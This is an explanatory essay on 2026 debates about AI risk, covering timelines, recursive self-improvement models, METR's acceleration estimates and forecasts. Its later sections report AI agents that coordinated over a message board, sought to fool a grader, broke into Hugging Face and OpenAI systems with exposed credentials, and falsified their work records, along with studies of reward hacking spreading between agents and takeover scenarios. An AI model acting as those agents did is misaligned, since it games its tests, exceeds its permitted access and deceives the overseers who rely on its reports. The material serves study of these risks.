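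### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many organizations have powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever it comes from.

Policies to contain a superintelligence can conflict with policies to protect people from those who misuse AI. Containment might require a few closely watched organizations to control all advanced AI. That would concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or dominate others than about a superintelligence escaping control, so they want more organizations to have AI to defend themselves.

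The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also argues that nonproliferation probably wouldn't work. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. The paper says open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay proliferation by only a few months, governments need to use that time to strengthen their defenses.

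Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent comes from computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and many are free. Attackers can use them, but so can the software's maintainers, who usually know it better. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that email filters and staff training protect against fraudulent emails better than a model's refusals do, because a model asked to write a persuasive message has no way to determine whether the user is a marketer or a thief. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic genes and tracking dangerous materials.

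Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whichever view of AI is right. But they acknowledge that encouraging open-weight models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would do it cautiously and change course if necessary. Changing course would be harder with open-weight models than with a licensing law, because a government can repeal the law but can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded.

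Slow adoption also doesn't strengthen the case for resilience because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganize. They also admit that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, which needs cooperation from many agencies and industries. Their 2025 essay doesn't cover military AI, so it offers little reassurance about the robot armies that make Davidson's coups possible.

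### Specialists instead of a general mind

Other critics object to human-level generality as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, seems good only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. People feel that their intelligence is general because they don't notice the many tasks they can't do.

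Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has answered that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such an AI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which avoids testing an endless list of skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, because a system with limited resources performs better when it concentrates on one job, so they see no reason for the same AI to predict protein shapes and do the laundry.

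This is a good argument against treating human ability as the endpoint, but it gives little reason to rule out superintelligence. A collection of specialist systems that could quickly learn to outdo people at biology, hacking and negotiation would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, much like Drexler's AI services. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern to learn, while the ones people care about have a lot in common, so one system could be very good at most of them.

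They also think language models are unreliable on long tasks because errors build up. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, has expressed this as a formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1 percent of the time. But the formula holds only if a single error ruins the answer and the model never corrects its own mistakes. Language models have since produced long proofs that pass computer checks, which would be very unlikely if both conditions held.

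### Science fiction and self-interest

Some critics suspect that doomsday scenarios are popular because they are useful to AI companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He said they tempt the leading AI companies because they help with recruiting. Guerrero-Saade also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to the story, which ABC News published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026).

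Companies have an incentive to warn that their products might end the world, because the warning also advertises how powerful the products are. Politicians can find the same language useful. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of rogue machines.

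But recruitment can't explain why everyone holds these views. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and MIRI wants governments to ban what these companies are trying to build. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were acting irresponsibly. Having a motive to make an argument also doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to trust companies' own statements less and to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

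### What the normal-technology view assumes

For Narayanan and Kapoor's view to be a safe basis for policy, most of the following has to be true:

1. Turning ability into products and widespread use remains slow, even if ability improves very quickly.
2. AI can't get around these delays by improving itself or by doing the work of adoption.
3. People using AI remain about as capable as AI alone at the tasks that matter most for gaining power.
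4. Companies and governments don't give AI systems power until those systems have proved reliable, even under pressure from competitors.
5. People can control AI through monitoring and limited access, even if its goals are wrong.
6. Defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do, and governments invest in defense early enough.
7. If the view is wrong, people find out in time to change course.

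Narayanan and Kapoor support the fourth assumption with the history of self-driving cars, in which the cautious Waymo did better than the less careful Cruise and Uber. This example is encouraging, but a car crash is easy to see and to blame on a manufacturer. They concede that safety has fared worse in social media, where it is much harder to prove what caused a harm.

### How the thesis fares in late 2026

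AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against any low limit on its ability. They mainly challenge the third assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor expected there to be few tasks at which AI would quickly surpass people, as it did at chess, and proving theorems now looks like one.

These results don't challenge their claim about adoption, and mathematics may be unusually easy for AI because a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks that can be checked this way and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, AI might be far better than people at proofs for years before it could run a company.

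Adoption is still gradual. In the third quarter of 2026, only 16 percent of US employees used AI at work every day, and 53 percent used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

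These figures support the first assumption so far. The Gallup and Census numbers show that many people and businesses still rarely or never use AI, and McKinsey's suggests that AI use often makes little difference to a company's results. But all three describe today's AI, which people mostly use as a tool. They don't show how quickly businesses would adopt a system that could do a whole job without help.

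Evidence of slow adoption is also more relevant to some worst cases than to others. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people throughout the economy, so slow adoption leaves more time to prevent it. The Sable story requires only one company to run one dangerous system, and a terrorist needs only one capable AI assistant. In *AI 2027*, the most important early adoption happens inside an AI company and would barely change national averages.

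The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also started inside an AI company, when OpenAI's agents tried to find out how a test they were taking was graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offers a "middle ground" between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have mostly treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment. The break-in supports Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to limit what AI systems can reach. But it counts against the 2025 guide's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not while they develop it, because these agents did damage before any customer had used them.

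Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In their 2025 guide, they said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, would not lead to superintelligence, because better designs can't remove obstacles in the outside world. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan stood by the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work. In November, he and his colleagues made measuring progress toward self-improvement one of the main aims of their new research organization, STABL.

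## How quickly AI could pass far beyond human ability

The speed of progress matters most to people who fear a sudden takeover. Suppose a company needs four months to test each new generation of AI, find its faults and change the training methods. If AI takes three years to go from the level of a good expert to far beyond anyone, the company has time for nine rounds of this work, many of them on systems that people can still contain. If it takes six months, the company has time for only one full round, and governments would have equally little time to react.

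Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a rapid jump in AI ability, since institutions could stop depending on people over three years or over 30. Speed matters more for coups, which don't require superintelligence, because a head start gives a larger advantage when progress is fast.

When AI will match the best human researchers is a separate question from how fast it will improve afterward. Someone could expect AI to reach that level in 2027 and still think superintelligence is decades away.

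### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for a sudden jump in AI ability. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

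This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Besides machines that rewrite their own code, Genewein and colleagues count AI that produces better training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already.

Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to an ability score, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large and keep coming at least as fast as before.

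### What current trends add up to

AI could also improve quickly without any explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly trends. Better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware. Better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computing, which is worth another factor of 3. Together they give:

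1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate has effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year. Rounded down to tenfold, that would be a thousandfold increase in three years. Some recent estimates put the yearly gain from algorithms at sixfold instead of threefold, which would raise total growth to 22.5-fold a year. If the gain from algorithms stayed at threefold and spending on hardware stopped growing, the total would fall to 4.5-fold. After five years, the higher rate gives 5.8-million-fold growth and the lower one about 1,800-fold.

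Nobody knows how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces, so we can't use either figure to predict when superintelligence will arrive. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, AI will improve at a steady pace even while effective compute grows explosively. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow explosively too. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

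### A model of self-improvement

A simple model shows when AI research done by AI would keep speeding up. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is how much AI work those chips can do, so doubling it doubles the research done per month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles.

To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same factor again from a larger starting total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. But AI is now doing research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

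2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | Almost 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 26 months |

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows down. With r = 1.5, each takes about 21 percent less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency by then. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, and it is the original meaning of a technological "singularity".

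No real system could follow that curve to the end. The fourth doubling would take only three months and the 20th about two days, but outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on LessWrong. AI could test many ideas on small models, but ideas that work only at large scale would have to wait for large training runs. The value of r would also fall as AI used up the easiest improvements, and every task needs some minimum amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth accelerates and then levels off.

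An explosion could end long before efficiency became infinite and still be enormous. At r = 1.5, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in 26 months. The main question for safety is whether growth levels off before or after AI far exceeds human ability, and no one knows where it would level off.

The model also assumes that research depends only on thinking. If experiments matter just as much and their supply is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up research by a factor of only √2 (about 1.41). Then even with r = 1.5, each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Assuming a fixed supply is probably too pessimistic, since more efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments. Companies would also keep buying chips, which would help in every case, including r = 0.7.

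### DeepMind's four pathways and what could slow them

Recursive self-improvement is only one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe:

1. Developers could keep scaling up, using more computing power, larger models and more data. The main uncertainty is how much ability this adds.
2. They could find a new method that replaces or greatly changes today's way of building AI. Nobody can predict when, or what problems the new method would have.
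3. Many AGI systems could form a collective that is far more capable than any member. Researchers understand poorly how such abilities emerge from large groups.
4. AI could improve AI. There is no earlier case from which to estimate whether the process would explode or soon run out.

These could happen at the same time, and progress on one could speed up the others. For example, more computing power would allow larger collectives, which could do more research on new methods.

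High-quality text for training will probably run out later this decade. Today's models can deteriorate when trained on text that other models wrote, though more capable systems might generate better data through simulations or by acting in the world. More computing power achieves little if a system searches blindly. Even in chess, the big gains came from programs that were better at choosing which moves to examine. Current models still struggle to learn continually, plan reliably and handle very long tasks, and more scale may or may not fix this. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each of these problems would slow progress.

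They also call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption" and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who objects to it on several grounds. One is that discoveries get harder to make. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that a process with many necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest one, so automating most of AI research may achieve little if experiments or chip factories can't keep up. Growth also needs energy and materials, which are limited. Finally, huge gains in hardware often bring modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for instance, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles.

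The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That suggests an r of around 5 for chips, far above the threshold, even though the discoveries were getting much harder. The chips weren't doing the research, so progress didn't explode. Thorstad's point about the slowest step is stronger, since fixed experiments could stop the acceleration in the model even at r = 1.5.

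### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

The best direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

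The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The researchers disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

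If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's progress comes partly from buying more computing power, so software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, which brings the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

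Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. But in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have gotten the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed, but only in late 2025.

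METR partly agrees, since its researchers think other causes played a larger role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted, and Anthropic redacted the evidence on that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives nostalgebraist some support. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of work companies train for.

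Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks METR's report makes early automation of AI research much more likely and a later intelligence explosion moderately more likely, though still "far from inevitable" (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). An explosion requires better AI to supply more research labor, the extra labor to speed up research, and the faster research to produce better AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than he used to, but the evidence on the second is mixed. Progress has doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most extreme bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still appear later.

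### Why pretraining loss fell faster

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, November 2026) analyzed 13 of the company's models, tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. On these trend lines, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years.

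This doesn't mean AI was improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, which this measure leaves out. The earlier trend in loss was therefore unusually slow, which makes the later one look more dramatic. Toby Ord worries that the bend in the graph could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens.

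The LessWrong user gw proposes that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then applied those improvements to larger and larger models, loss would fall quickly without much help from AI. The next year of data could help distinguish this explanation from AI self-improvement, because a backlog of human ideas should run out, while self-improvement should keep loss falling at least as fast.

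Broader measures of ability don't show the same break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without gaining as much from a long chain of reasoning.

### Judgment and messy work

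AI research also requires good judgment about what to try, and AI is weaker at this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgment is hard to train because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

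Estimates of what AI can do also far exceed what it does in ordinary work. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, and on its original tests the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every four months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of this kind with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates overstate the length of task AI can complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

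This is the best evidence that AI research is further from being automated than benchmarks suggest. Progress inside the companies may still be fast, because AI that handles one-hour tasks can save researchers a lot of time. But if people have to make the important choices, their speed will limit the whole process, and we will learn little from r until AI can make those choices too.

### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

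The AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough to show how much they depend on the latest evidence. One of its milestones, the "automated coder", is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", covers all the intellectual work in AI research.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
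|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, but median dates somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, with an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

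The first forecast comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65 percent estimate to about 75 percent.

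Coding agents then improved faster than the forecasters expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland's median moved by even more. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little but added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

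The November forecast changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and even in their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching it by then was less than 4 percent. They now estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

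Their methods don't all give the same date for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending recent trends gives mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods use the same METR assessment or Anthropic's own data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement based on independent evidence.

Others have also brought their dates forward. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 account described a gradual loss of control, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Lifland and colleagues give METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their new forecast. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speedup was a one-time gain, they would have to move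 their forecast much of the way back toward their August dates.

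## Whether advanced AI would act against people

Rapid progress would lead to the takeover MIRI fears only if it produced AI with lasting goals that its developers did not intend. All three takeover stories assume this, and until recently people argued about it mostly through analogies with evolution and animal breeding. In 2026 researchers got more direct evidence when large numbers of AI agents broke rules, sometimes by working together.

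### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives each agent a program with a known security flaw and tells the agent to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Getting the flag any other way is against the rules. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

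ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages in a system the agents used to install software, and asked for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the system as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI.

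Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated grader would check the record of their work and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they could already calculate.

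One agent organized much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents were trying to get information about the grader from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack.

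Most of the agents stopped on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19, after a security alert.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, 66 as seeking credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, and 21 as aiming to help their peers.

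The agents' underlying goal was to pass the test people had given them. Their methods were more worrying, because they collected access and credentials that would be useful for almost any goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some stopped considering their own tasks at all, and one wrote in its reasoning that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

Several agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could ruin their own chances, and one organizer asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in each agent. But a group can keep pursuing a goal even if none of its members lasts very long. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer greatly expanded the project.

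Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One judged it malicious and did not take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and no agent sent the email. A third wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". In three to six of the transcripts, an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

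At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader. They rarely discussed deceiving people, which a secret takeover would require, but the false entries could also mislead a person who read them.

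The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted such investigators to have the kind of access that air-crash investigators get.

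### A warning of takeover or a failure of security

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls the agents in the attack a "fanatically devoted collective". The attack led him to worry that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was one of his two main reasons for proposing to slow AI development.

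Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had expected a few stray agents looking for answers, but found more than a thousand working on long projects. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack seems to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she has in mind, agents at an AI company keep hidden copies of themselves running on its computers, weaken its monitoring and draw each new model into the group, while the company hands over more and more of its work. She thinks agents will probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. She also says the agents in the July attack "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky".

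Other experts see a security failure. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story in Hürriyet Daily News, the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that OpenAI's isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who had dismissed doomsday arguments as science fiction, calls the attack an example of negligence.

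OpenAI's findings partly support them. It ran these tests without many of the protections that its customers' systems have. When it later restored the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by as much as 100-fold or more. OpenAI's current monitoring would also have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. During an earlier training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training had reinforced this.

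But that last finding also supports the other side. People gave the agents the goal of passing the test, but nobody asked them to deceive a grader or break into another company, and their instructions restricted them to one method. If training accidentally rewarded such behavior, the result is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Training seems to have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted, and MIRI's argument requires only that, not a machine that rebels against its training.

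A hundredfold improvement may not be enough either when so many agents are running. Suppose 10 percent of 30,000 agents would attack outside systems without the extra protections. If the protections cut that number by a factor of 100, 30 agents would still attack, and in July a single agent started the message board.

The critics have a stronger case against Amodei's forecast. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it is "completely unrealistic" for today's best models to spread across the internet, because they need massive data centers to run. Sabin (2026), in *The agents that could take over the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, who says that defenders have a place to cut off a swarm that runs on commercial models, and that attackers using open models still have to pay for computing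 power. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify doubts that "taking over" the internet is a clear idea, because the internet consists of so many different networks.

Even if these objections are right, a swarm could do a great deal of damage. The hijacked computers in a botnet only have to follow the AI's orders, not run it, so one data center could direct millions of them. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggests that a system could also obtain computing power from an outside provider. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers, which seems plausible. Amodei makes a larger claim, but he gives few details about how a swarm would control so many separate networks and keep control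 once people responded.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face attack was one uncontrolled event, so it can't show which circumstances mattered. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied them one at a time in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent could report the bad test or submit a correct program that failed it, while a dishonest one could write a program that gave the wrong answer the test required.

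Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams, who cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

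Seeing others cheat had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater and no label showing whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

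The results suggest that testing agents one at a time can miss misbehavior, because an agent that nearly always behaves well alone may behave very differently in a group. They give less reason to worry that the agents had formed lasting goals. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The tendency to cheat seems to have come mostly from what the agents had just read. Many cited the earlier acceptance as permission, which looks more like following a bad example than pursuing a secret aim.

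Vaid used a single OpenAI model for most of the experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but a model that cheated 3.5 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of matching that record. At that rate, 100,000 agents in the same situation would cheat about 3,500 times. In another 2026 study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

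### Cheating rates by model

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

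| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
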